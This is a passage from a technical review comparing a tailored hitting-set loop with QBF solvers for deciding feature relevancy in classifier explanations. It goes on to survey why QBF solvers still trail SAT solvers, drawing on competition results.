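| 9 | none | | | |

By the end, H contains a clause for each of the six contrastive explanations and each of the two subset-minimal explanations. Whenever t is irrelevant, the loop has to find every explanation of both kinds before it can stop. If it has not yet found a subset-minimal explanation Z, the set Z plus t remains a possible candidate, because it is sufficient and contains no other subset-minimal explanation, and so satisfies every clause in H. Likewise, if it has not yet found a contrastive explanation Y, the set of all features outside Y satisfies every clause in H and remains a possible candidate.

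A "no" answer can therefore take a very long time. If we add an irrelevant feature to the earlier rule with 11 out of 20 features, there are 167,960 subset-minimal explanations and 184,756 contrastive ones, so proving that the extra feature is irrelevant takes more than 350,000 rounds. A "yes" for any of the other 20 features requires only one suitable candidate, such as a set of exactly 11 features that includes it.

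The run printed in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) is shorter than this argument allows. The classifier predicts class 1 when at least two of features 1 to 3 are 1, and the target is feature 4, which has no effect. The instance has three explanations of each kind, but the printed run stops after five clauses. Its last row treats {2,3,4} as insufficient, although features 2 and 3 guarantee the class. With the clause in that row corrected, the run needs two more clauses before it can stop.

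Like the earlier loops, this one always terminates, because it never tries the same candidate twice. It also works for any model with a sufficiency check. For random forests, that check is a SAT call on a single copy of the forest, with different features fixed each time.

### Small forests

The experiment used 27 public datasets and random forests with trees of depth 4 to 6. Nine datasets had at most 16 features, and their forests had no more than 30 trees. For each dataset, Huang and colleagues drew 200 samples, or used all rows if there were fewer, and picked a random target feature for each sample.

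The comparison included two QBF solvers, DepQBF and CAQE, both in their default configurations. DepQBF is the search-based solver from the earlier sections, and CAQE refines by clauses much as QESTO does. CAQE ran with Bloqqer, which simplifies formulas beforehand. The tailored loop was a Python prototype that used the SAT solver Glucose 4. It used none of the reductions described above, so its clauses were longer than those in the toy runs. Everything ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, with time limits of 1,200 seconds per query and five hours per dataset.

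The table gives the average seconds per query on the small forests, first for queries answered "yes" and then for those answered "no". The averages exclude queries that timed out.

| Dataset | Features | Answered "yes" | DepQBF | CAQE | Tailored loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| monk3 | 6 | 22% | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| mofn | 10 | 40% | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
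| iris | 4 | 52% | 0.11 / 0.09 | 1.56 / 1.79 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| hayes_roth | 4 | 71% | 0.07 / 0.08 | 2.30 / 2.94 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| n_thyroid | 5 | 83% | 4.24 / 0.97 | 2.23 / 2.18 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| ecoli | 7 | 60% | 1.40 / 29.38 | 3.91 / 2.25 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| glass2 | 9 | 87% | 18.5 / 48.38 | 1.26 / 1.73 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| votes_84 | 16 | 97% | 66.51 / 36.46 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.05 |
| crx | 15 | 90% | timeout | 12.1 / 36.70 | 0.03 / 0.05 |

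The loop was fastest on every dataset. Huang and colleagues describe it as mostly at least ten times faster than the QBF solvers. That is true of CAQE on every dataset, but DepQBF took only about two to nine times as long as the loop on the first four datasets in the table. Those gaps are only hundredths of a second, and start-up time could account for much of them. DepQBF was faster than CAQE on these four datasets, but on votes_84 it averaged over a minute per "yes" answer, while CAQE averaged less than a second.

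The row for crx is simplified. DepQBF started 21 queries before the five hours ran out, solved six and timed out on 14. The paper's text gives 14 as the number solved, but the running times it lists rule this out.

### Forests with 100 trees

The other 18 datasets had 21.5 features on average, and each forest had 100 trees, a size that Huang and colleagues consider typical of practical use. The loop answered every query within the time limit. The QBF solvers spent most of their five hours on queries that timed out and never reached most of the others. In the table, the times and rounds are averages for "yes" and "no" answers. The last two columns give the number of queries each QBF solver answered, calculated from the timeouts and total times in the paper.

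| Dataset | Features | Seconds, loop | Rounds, loop | Solved by DepQBF | Solved by CAQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| appendicitis | 7 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 4 / 20 | 4 | 13 |
| shuttle | 9 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 14 / 31 | 1 | 11 |
| magic | 10 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 14 / 36 | 7 | 6 |
| vowel | 13 | 4.1 / 5.7 | 19 / 56 | 6 | 4 |
| pendigits | 16 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 18 / 70 | 1 | 2 |
| segmentation | 19 | 1.6 / 4.5 | 45 / 290 | 1 | 2 |
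| ring | 20 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 20 / 130 | 5 | 58 |
| twonorm | 20 | 0.3 / 10.6 | 25 / 2,606 | 3 | 1 |
| ann_thyroid | 21 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 33 / 75 | 8 | 35 |
| waveform_21 | 21 | 1.2 / 12.6 | 47 / 943 | 2 | 0 |
| agaricus_lepiota | 22 | 0.2 / 4.7 | 52 / 2,538 | 2 | 54 |
| mushroom | 22 | 0.2 / 2.8 | 46 / 1,375 | 3 | 24 |
| collins | 23 | 3.4 / 0.4 | 38 / 16 | 1 | 2 |
| hypothyroid | 25 | 0.4 / 1.3 | 32 / 324 | 0 | 4 |
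| allbp | 29 | 2.6 / 4.3 | 65 / 261 | 2 | 2 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 6.4 / 0.6 | 1,272 / 232 | 1 | 0 |
| kr_vs_kp | 36 | 0.6 / 20.5 | 285 / 11,261 | 6 | 15 |
| texture | 40 | 6.9 / 62.0 | 210 / 5,522 | 0 | 0 |

DepQBF started 323 queries on these forests, solved 53 and timed out on 262. CAQE started 489, solved 233 and timed out on 244. The remaining 8 DepQBF queries and 12 CAQE queries were still running when time ran out. Some of the solved queries were trivial, because no tree in the forest tested the target feature.

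Counting solved queries out of 200 would make the QBF solvers look worse than they were, because it would treat queries they never reached as failures. CAQE solved nearly half of the queries it started, but many of these took several minutes, while the loop needed a few seconds or less on most datasets. On texture, both QBF solvers timed out on all 15 queries they started.

The round counts are consistent with the argument about irrelevant features. On all but two datasets, showing that a feature was irrelevant took more rounds than showing that one was relevant, and on kr_vs_kp it took about 40 times as many. The round counts also give an upper bound on the number of explanations: the kr_vs_kp instances with irrelevant features had, on average, at most about 11,000 explanations of both kinds combined. On a model with millions of explanations per instance, the loop would fail on these queries,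 however fast the SAT calls were.

However, few of the queries were hard ones, where the answer is "no". On half of the 18 datasets, at least 90 per cent of the answers were "yes", and the 62-second average for a "no" on texture comes from only about six queries. An auditor who hopes to confirm that a model does not use age would mostly ask hard queries.

### How fair the comparison is

Huang and colleagues were testing their own method, but several of their choices favoured the QBF solvers or at least did not disadvantage them. Both sides used the two-copy simplification, so neither had the advantage of a better formulation. The averages for the small forests exclude timeouts, and only the QBF solvers timed out. CAQE ran with a preprocessor, and the loop ran without its optional clause reductions. The code and data are public.

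Formula size does not explain the gap either. On the small forests, the QBF had 1.9 to 2.5 times as many clauses as the SAT encoding, because it contains two copies of the forest and more vote comparisons. Yet on votes_84 the loop returned "yes" thousands of times faster than DepQBF.

They also tried the two-block version of the formula on the small datasets. It was still at least ten times slower than the loop, and in most cases significantly slower than the three-block version. Both encodings were therefore slower than the loop, but both had to be in clause form, and the three-block version kept copy t in the innermost block. Copy t does not depend on y in that version, so its variables could also go in the first block with the selectors, where a solver might handle them differently.

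The choice of solvers leaves a larger gap. The comparison omitted GhostQ and QuAbS, which read circuits without converting them to clauses, and RAReQS and AReQS, the solvers closest in design to the tailored loop. The basic two-block refinement loop would suit this query well if it kept one copy of the forest in its abstraction to guarantee that X without t has a counterexample. Each failed candidate would then add one clause requiring the loop to select a feature on which the counterexample differs from v. On the toy instance with t = 6, such a loop has to find the six contrastive explanations but neither of the two subset-minimal ones. Its candidates would be harder to compute because each involves the forest, and only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

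Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches only on random forests, which they chose because a direct comparison requires models that can be encoded as QBFs. A QBF solver is hardly an option for a neural network with real-valued weights, but the loop could call an SMT or MILP solver. The loop's speed on neural networks is unknown, but oracle calls for them were slow in the 2019 experiments, which suggests that thousands of rounds would take too long.

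In his 2026 talk at the SAT conference, Marques-Silva repeats the conclusion that refinement is "orders of magnitude more efficient" than a direct encoding as a QBF, and presents it as an argument for problem-specific algorithms. He is a co-author of the 2023 paper and cites no new comparison, so the talk does not confirm the result independently. The claim is well supported for the two solvers and forests of 100 trees. For the smallest forests it is too strong, and for QBF solvers as a group it goes beyond the evidence. The paper itself suggests another use for its formulas, as a new benchmark for QBF developers. (The next section looks at why QBF solvers struggle more generally.)

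### Models on which relevancy is easier

Deciding relevancy does not always require the second level. As Marques-Silva notes, a feature occurs in some subset-minimal explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. In a decision tree, each leaf of another class gives the set of features that an input must change to reach it, and the subset-minimal sets among these are the contrastive explanations. There are no more of them than leaves, so one can list them all and check whether any contains t. Relevancy can therefore be decided in polynomial time for decision trees, although finding a minimum-size explanation is still NP-hard because it requires a smallest hitting set of that list.

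For other models with a polynomial-time sufficiency check, relevancy is in NP. Huang, Cooper and colleagues prove that it can also be NP-hard for them. One of their proofs concerns *monotonic* classifiers, in which raising the value of a feature never lowers the class. Take the formula

> (p or q) and (not p or not q),

replace "not p" and "not q" with new features p' and q', and let the classifier output 1 exactly when

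> (p and p') or (q and q') or (t and (p or q) and (p' or q')).

Every feature in the instance is 1. If a set fixes both p and p', it is sufficient without t. A subset-minimal explanation that contains t can therefore fix at most one feature from each pair, and these choices give an assignment for the original formula. The explanation {t, p, q'} corresponds to "p true, q false", which satisfies the formula. The feature t is relevant exactly when the original formula has a satisfying assignment.

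The same paper tests the tailored loop on monotonic classifiers, for which checking sufficiency does not require a solver. The check runs the classifier twice, first with all free features at their lowest values and then with all of them at their highest. If both runs give class c, so does every input in between. The models were deep lattice networks, which are neural networks guaranteed to be monotonic, trained on five datasets. With 200 queries per dataset, the average time ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 seconds, and the slowest query took 40 seconds. More than 97 per cent of the time was spent running the network, and almost none was spent finding candidates.

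A single SAT call is enough to decide feature relevancy for *d-DNNF circuits*. These consist of "and" and "or" gates, where the inputs of an "and" gate never share a variable and no two inputs of an "or" gate are ever true together. One can check whether such a circuit can still output 1 with some features fixed by setting every leaf to true unless a fixed feature contradicts it, then evaluating the circuit once. This works because the branches of an "and" gate depend on different features, so each can reach 1 independently. For an instance of class 0, the fixed set is sufficient exactly when the result is 0. This check removes the "for all" quantifier, so two copies of the circuit that share their selectors can express the whole relevancy query as an ordinary SAT formula.

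Huang, Cooper and colleagues tested this on 11 circuits, with 100 queries per circuit. The circuits had 183 to 513 features, many more than the largest forest had. The average time per query ranged from 0.5 to 23 seconds, but the slowest query took almost 16 minutes. An extended version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 2026.

The relevancy query also extends to inputs with missing values. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a decision tree that diagnoses dengue fever from six measurements. For a patient whose temperature and neutrophil count are unknown, the tree can narrow the result only to "dengue likely" or "dengue probable". A set of known measurements is sufficient if it guarantees that the result is one of these two. A sufficient set stays sufficient when measurements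 are added, so the two-check test and the loop remain valid. A doctor could use them to check whether an expensive blood test the patient has already had plays a part in any explanation of the diagnosis.

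## 2016 to 2026: why QBF solvers still trail SAT solvers

The random-forest experiment compared two QBF solvers with a tailored loop on a single query. Competitions provide broader evidence because they run many solvers on formulas from many fields.

### What the competitions measured

The organisers of the latest QBF competition presented its results on 19 July 2026. CAQE, together with the preprocessor Bloqqer, won the main track, in which all formulas were lists of clauses, by solving 154 of 306 (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026, *The QBF Gallery 2026*). In a second track, for formulas written as circuits, cqesto won with 222 of 376. CAQE had also won the main track three years earlier, with 231 of 377 (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026, *The QBF Gallery 2023*). For SAT, the winner of the main track in the 2025 competition solved 327 of 400 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of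 SAT Competition 2025*).

| Track | Formulas | Seconds per formula | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition 2025, main track | 400 | 5,000 | 82% |
| QBF Gallery 2023, clauses | 377 | 900 | 61% |
| QBF Gallery 2026, clauses | 306 | 900 | 50% |
| QBF Gallery 2026, circuits | 376 | 900 | 59% |

These percentages do not measure the gap between the two kinds of solver, because SAT solvers had more than five times as long for each formula. The organisers of the 2026 Gallery also tested all new formulas for up to 300 seconds and discarded those that every solver could solve, which lowers the winner's share. The fall from 61 to 50 per cent is not a sign of decline, since the two events used different formulas and CAQE ran with different preprocessors. CAQE solved 55 per cent in 2023 with Bloqqer alone.

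The gap is clearer in the competition entries. SAT Competition 2025 had 26 sequential solvers. The 2026 winner combined the SAT solver Kissat with Satsuma, a symmetry-exploiting tool that had just won awards at two conferences, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes. The organisers of the QBF Gallery, by contrast, had to take most of the programs from earlier years. The only new submission to the circuit track was Qute, whose three versions came last. Both cqesto and the runner-up, QuAbS, use algorithms published by 2018.

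Explanation queries need only two quantifier blocks, but formulas with two blocks can still be hard to solve. The QBF Gallery's call for entries included a separate 2QBF track, like the one in QBFLIB's *QBF Evaluation 2018*, but none of the five tracks in the published results is for 2QBF. The clause track included two families of two-block formulas. One encodes inference problems from probabilistic logic programming, with about 6,000 clauses per formula, and solvers solved all 30. The other encodes comparisons between versions of configurable products, from bicycles to the Linux kernel, and its formulas average about 618,000 clauses. Nine of its 16 formulas remained unsolved in the trial runs.

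### The cost of clause form

When a formula is written as a list of clauses, the universal player wins by making one clause false, while the existential player has to make all of them true, including those that only define auxiliary variables. Hecking-Harbusch and Tentrup call this imbalance inherent in solving formulas in clause form. This is one reason their solver, QuAbS, works on a form in which a formula and its negation have the same structure.

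The toy classifier shows the effect of the imbalance. Its class is "a or b", where a stands for "x1 and x2" and b for "x3 and x4 and x5". Once features 1 and 2 are fixed at 1, a is true, so the class is 1 whatever the value of b. A solver that reads the circuit can detect this immediately. A basic search-based solver that has only the clauses must also satisfy the four that define b. Each win it records for the existential player covers either the case where features 3, 4 and 5 are all 1 or a case where one of them is 0, so it needs further records for the other cases. In the rule with twenty groups of three features, such a solver has to work through the same 524,000 or so combinations as the basic refinement loop.

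Preprocessors can repair some of the damage by removing variables and clauses that have no effect on the answer. Heisinger and colleagues measured how much this helps on 356 formulas. RAReQS solved 58 of the original formulas, 159 after preprocessing with Bloqqer and 168 after preprocessing with HQSpre. No preprocessor was best for every solver, so a user may have to try several.

The 2023 Gallery also allows a fairly direct comparison of the two formats, because three versions of QuAbS ran on the same circuits:

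| Version | Formulas solved |
|---|---|
| QuAbS on the circuit | 258 |
| Translation into clauses, then HQSpre and CAQE | 203 |
| QuAbS first, then the translation if QuAbS finds no answer | 286 |

Working on clauses reduced the number of formulas solved by about a fifth, even with a preprocessor and that year's best clause-based solver. But the combined version solved at least 30 formulas that QuAbS alone did not, so clause form is sometimes the better choice. The difference was larger in the 2026 Gallery. After circuit preprocessing, cqesto solved 239 of 376 formulas and QuAbS 220, while CAQE solved 93 after they were translated into clauses. This comparison puts CAQE at a disadvantage because it ran without Bloqqer, which raised its score in the clause track from 138 to 163.

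The formulas about configurable products are a counterexample. As circuits, they average about 20,000 variables. Translating them into clauses raises this to about 428,000, and nearly all the added variables are auxiliary. Yet in the trial runs, solvers answered 11 of the 20 submitted formulas in clause form and only 6 as circuits. The comparison is imperfect because more solvers took part in the clause track and the organisers later disqualified some of them, but it suggests that good preprocessing can outweigh the loss of structure.

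### Why no single design wins

Beyersdorff, Pulina and colleagues note that conflict-driven clause learning dominates SAT solving. At least twelve of the 26 sequential solvers in the 2025 competition have "Kissat" in their names. Developers can build on each other's improvements because they work on closely related programs.

QBF solvers have no such common design. A solver's completed run amounts to a proof of its answer, and search-based and expansion-based solvers produce different kinds of proof. Some formulas have short proofs of one kind and only exponentially long proofs of the other. Faster hardware or better tuning does not remove this difference.

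The PARITY family is an example. Leaving out its auxiliary variables, the formula of size n is

> there are x1, ..., xn such that for all z: z differs from the parity of x1, ..., xn,

where the parity is 1 if an odd number of the x variables are 1, and 0 otherwise. The formula is false because the universal player can always set z to the parity.

An expansion-based solver makes one copy of the formula for z = 0, which requires an odd number of ones, and one for z = 1, which requires an even number. The auxiliary variables compute the parity step by step, first for x1 and x2, then with x3 added, up to the last variable. A SAT solver can show at each step that the auxiliary variable must have the same value in both copies. At the last step this contradicts the requirement that the parities differ. The length of this proof grows only linearly with n.

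A search-based solver first assigns values to the x variables and learns clauses from the assignments that fail. Flipping any one x variable changes the parity and therefore the winning value of z, so the first learned clauses that contain only x variables must contain all n of them. Each such clause rules out a single assignment. Proofs of this kind grow exponentially with n.

In the EQ family, expansion is the weaker method. The formula is true if some choice of x1, ..., xn differs from every choice of u1, ..., un in at least one position. It is false because the universal player can set each ui equal to xi. Each such assignment rules out only one candidate, so a refinement loop needs all 2^n of them.

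Heisinger and colleagues ran solvers on each family at each size from 5 to 75, stopping a solver at the first size it could not finish in 15 minutes.

| Solver | PARITY, sizes solved | EQ, sizes solved |
|---|---|---|
| RAReQS (expansion) | 71 | 10 |
| Qute (search) | 16 | 71 |
| DepQBF (search) | 42 | 68 |
| CAQE with Bloqqer | 71 | 71 |

Qute learns during a run which variables really depend on each other, and this probably helps it on EQ. Search alone does not explain the good results there, because one version of MiniQU, which is also search-based, solved only 19 sizes.

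CAQE with Bloqqer solved every size of all fourteen families in 2023, but new families in the 2026 Gallery showed that it does not combine the strengths of both methods. One of these families is a two-block problem about a formula with n clauses of three literals. The solver must decide whether one player can set half of the variables so that, whatever the other player does, some clause has only true or only false literals. CAQE with Bloqqer solved it up to n = 13 and RAReQS up to 11, while Qute and DynQBF solved every size up to the largest, 70. DynQBF, which breaks a formula into small connected parts, did this even though it came last in the main track, where it solved 25 formulas.

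Choosing the right solver for each formula, or running several at once, can solve many more formulas than using the winning solver alone. In the circuit track, the winner, cqesto, solved 222 formulas, but at least one solver succeeded on 297. In the clause track, the corresponding numbers were 154 and 188, not counting the disqualified solvers.

### Worst-case complexity and engineering

QBF is also harder than SAT in theory, even under some restrictions that make SAT easy. One is low *treewidth*, meaning that the connections between a formula's variables resemble a tree. Ganian and Gründel (2026), in *Bilateral Treewidth for QBF*, recall that SAT is tractable for such formulas, but QBF remains PSPACE-complete even when the treewidth is constant. This hardness result requires an unlimited number of quantifier blocks, so it does not apply to explanation queries.

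The number of blocks is a poor guide to difficulty in practice. Solvers solved 59 of 68 formulas about general game playing, although these switch between "there is" and "for all" up to 72 times. The family they struggled with most, which is about finding simpler versions of certain automata, has only two switches and about 15,000 clauses. Across the families in the clause track, Peyrer and Pulina found no strong correlation between difficulty and either size or number of blocks.

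Outdated SAT solvers inside QBF solvers and a lack of memory are not the main causes of the gap either. Replacing the SAT solver in DepQBF with a modern one, CaDiCaL, raised the number of solved formulas only from 138 to 139, and in cqesto from 220 to 222. The effect was larger when cqesto ran with a circuit preprocessor, solving 239 formulas with CaDiCaL and 213 without it. Raising the memory limit from 8 to 128 GB had no significant effect on the clause track. In 2023, more memory had raised the number of formulas RAReQS solved from 65 to 73, but CAQE's results did not change.

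### Missing certificates, cores and optimizers

In 2025, developers could choose among three families of formally verified checkers for the proofs that the SAT Competition requires. Codel and colleagues estimate that checking a proof takes roughly as long as finding it.

Solvers in the QBF Gallery can answer "true" or "false" without a certificate. The organisers promised a track with certificates only if enough developers took part, and the 2026 results do not include one. In the trial runs, 13 solver versions returned "true" for a formula about the game Connect Four and six returned "false". The organisers used DepQBF to produce a certificate, which confirmed that the formula was true, and disqualified the six that had returned "false". One of these, a version of a new solver called HybridQBF, had solved 166 formulas in the main track, more than the official winner. Its developers later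 traced the errors to one build of the preprocessor HQSpre.

*The QBF Gallery* (Lonsing, Seidl and Van Gelder, 2015) already describes frameworks for certifying QBF answers, but producing certificates usually means giving up some of the solver's optimizations and much of its preprocessing. Hecking-Harbusch and Tentrup report that in the 2016 evaluation, the best solver with certificates solved less than half as many formulas as the best one without. QuAbS is an exception because producing certificates adds almost nothing to its running time.

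The user often needs the certificate itself. It contains the plan in a planning problem or the error trace in a verification problem, as Seidl notes in *Models and Counter-Models of Quantified Boolean Formulas*. For a minimum-size query, "true" means only that some set of k features is sufficient, and the bank also needs to know which features these are.

Programs that use a solver as an oracle also need to change a few assumptions between calls and identify which assumptions led to a negative answer. DepQBF supports both, but Niskanen and colleagues had to modify RAReQS to get unsatisfiable cores from it. Optimization has even less support. SAT users who want an optimal solution can use MaxSAT solvers, which have their own evaluation. The QBF Gallery has no comparable track, so a user who wants the smallest sufficient set usually has to program the search over k.

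### Few users and few test problems

Chen (2025) writes in the *Call for submissions* for that year's QBF workshop that QBF, unlike SAT, is not yet widely used for practical problems, and that its solvers generally do not scale well enough for industry. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, lists fifteen major competitions that were represented at a research seminar in October 2025. The list includes events for SAT, MaxSAT and pseudo-Boolean solvers but none for QBF.

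Because QBF solvers have few users, realistic formulas are also scarce. The new formulas in the 2026 clause track came from five submissions, and those in the circuit track from two. About half of the circuit track came from a 2020 evaluation. None of the newly submitted families concerns explanations of classifiers, so developers have had little reason to tune their solvers for such queries. It is hard to say how much a few years of such tuning would help, because nobody has tested it.

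### When the oracle has to be a QBF solver

In the 2016 experiments on abduction, the hitting set loop failed with a QBF solver, but it did not need one, because one or two SAT calls could check each candidate. For some queries, checking a candidate is itself a quantified problem. Suppose a bank wants the smallest set of features that, once fixed, guarantees that an applicant can get a loan on some terms, whatever the values of the other features. This query has the form "there is a set such that for all inputs there are terms ...", so checking a single set requires a 2QBF call.

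Niskanen and colleagues developed the hitting set method for queries of this kind. They look for a smallest contradictory subset of a QBF whose condition consists of several parts joined by "and". Such a subset contains as few parts as possible that already make the whole formula false.

The complexity of deciding whether a QBF with k quantifier blocks has a contradictory subset of at most p parts depends on the first quantifier. If the formula begins with "there is", the problem is complete for level k + 1 of the polynomial hierarchy, one level higher than evaluating the formula. With k = 1, this is the ordinary smallest-MUS problem, which is Sigma-2-complete. If the formula begins with "for all", the problem is complete only for level k, because one can guess the subset and the universal player's winning first move together in a single block.

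Their main application is *abstract argumentation*, which studies sets of arguments that attack each other. Suppose argument b attacks argument q, and both c and d attack b. Accepting c or d then defends q. A *strong explanation* for accepting q is a set of arguments that keeps q defensible whichever other arguments are present. Both {q,c} and {q,d} are strong explanations, but {q} is not, because b might be present while c and d are both absent.

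The loop finds a smallest strong explanation as follows:

1. It begins with the empty set and asks the QBF solver for a situation in which q is not defensible. The solver might return the situation where only q and b are present.
2. It tries to add more arguments to this situation without making q defensible. Adding c or d fails, so every explanation must contain c or d. The failed attempt with c also shows that {q,b,c} is an explanation, which gives an upper bound of three.
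3. It looks for another situation and finds one where b, c and d are present but q is missing. Every explanation must therefore contain q.
4. A smallest set that hits both {c,d} and {q} is {q,c}. The QBF solver finds no situation that defeats it, so it is a smallest explanation.

As in the loop for classifiers, the smallest hitting set gives a lower bound. The failed attempts in step 2 give upper bounds without extra calls.

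Niskanen and colleagues tested the loop on argument collections from a 2019 competition, with a limit of one hour per problem. They used two definitions of an acceptable set of arguments. An *admissible* set contains no attacks among its members and counterattacks every attacker. A *stable* set also contains no internal attacks, and it attacks every argument outside it. The table compares the best version of the loop with each QBF solver.

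| Task | Problems | RAReQS | DepQBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain acceptance, admissible sets | 324 | 324 | 221 |
| Explain acceptance, stable sets | 312 | 150 | 200 |
| Explain rejection, stable sets | 312 | 156 | 181 |

With RAReQS, the loop solved every problem for admissible sets, each in less than 1,000 seconds. Niskanen and colleagues describe it as the first practical approach to explaining acceptance in this way. QBF solvers are therefore fast enough to serve as oracles on some realistic problems, but which solver is better depends on the definition of acceptability.

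A second experiment shows how much it matters how the query is written. Niskanen and colleagues took 719 two-block and 905 three-block formulas that RAReQS could refute within a second, and searched for the smallest contradictory subset of each. They had to add a block of selectors to the front of each formula, which they could bind with either "there is" or "for all". The new block merges with the formula's first block if their quantifiers match; otherwise the formula grows by a block. In both groups, the best results came from versions in which the blocks merged.

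### What a general solver can offer

QBF solvers can easily handle some families of two-level problems. One family in the 2023 Gallery is about whether part of an electronic circuit can be rebuilt with fewer gates. It resembles the minimum-size query because each formula states that there is a small circuit that produces an acceptable output for every input. At least one solver found the answer for each of the 30 formulas. The same was true of 27 formulas used to compare several runs of a system, for instance to check whether secret data can influence public output. These have at most two blocks but contain 3.8 million gates on average.

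Neither result shows that a QBF solver beats a loop written for the same problem. The closest case is the quantified MaxSAT algorithm for smallest MUSes, which beat a specialised program before the hitting set loop outperformed both.

The clearest advantage of QBF is compactness. A planning problem with 1,000 objects may need the same rule for each object, so a SAT formula would contain 1,000 copies of it. A QBF can state the rule once and use ten universal variables to number the objects, since 2^10 is 1,024. Heisinger and colleagues describe chemical synthesis formulas that use this method. These formulas have on average about 16,000 variables, of which only 13 are universal, and solvers answered 16 of the 20 selected for the competition. Chen argues that for some problems the SAT formulas become too large for even the most efficient solvers.

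A general solver also saves its user some reasoning. The tailored loops in this field rely on monotonicity, which the search for circuits inside a neural network lacks. In that search, a loop that discarded all subsets of a failed candidate could miss the correct answer. Adapting the loop would require a new rule for learning from failures and a proof that the rule is safe. With a QBF solver, the user only has to write down the new condition, provided the model can be expressed in Boolean logic.

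A tailored loop is worth writing for a query that many people will ask, such as feature relevancy, because it is faster. Encoding a new query as a QBF is a quick way to get answers on small models. Those answers can later be used to test a tailored loop, since an error in its learning rule may make its answers differ from the QBF solver's.
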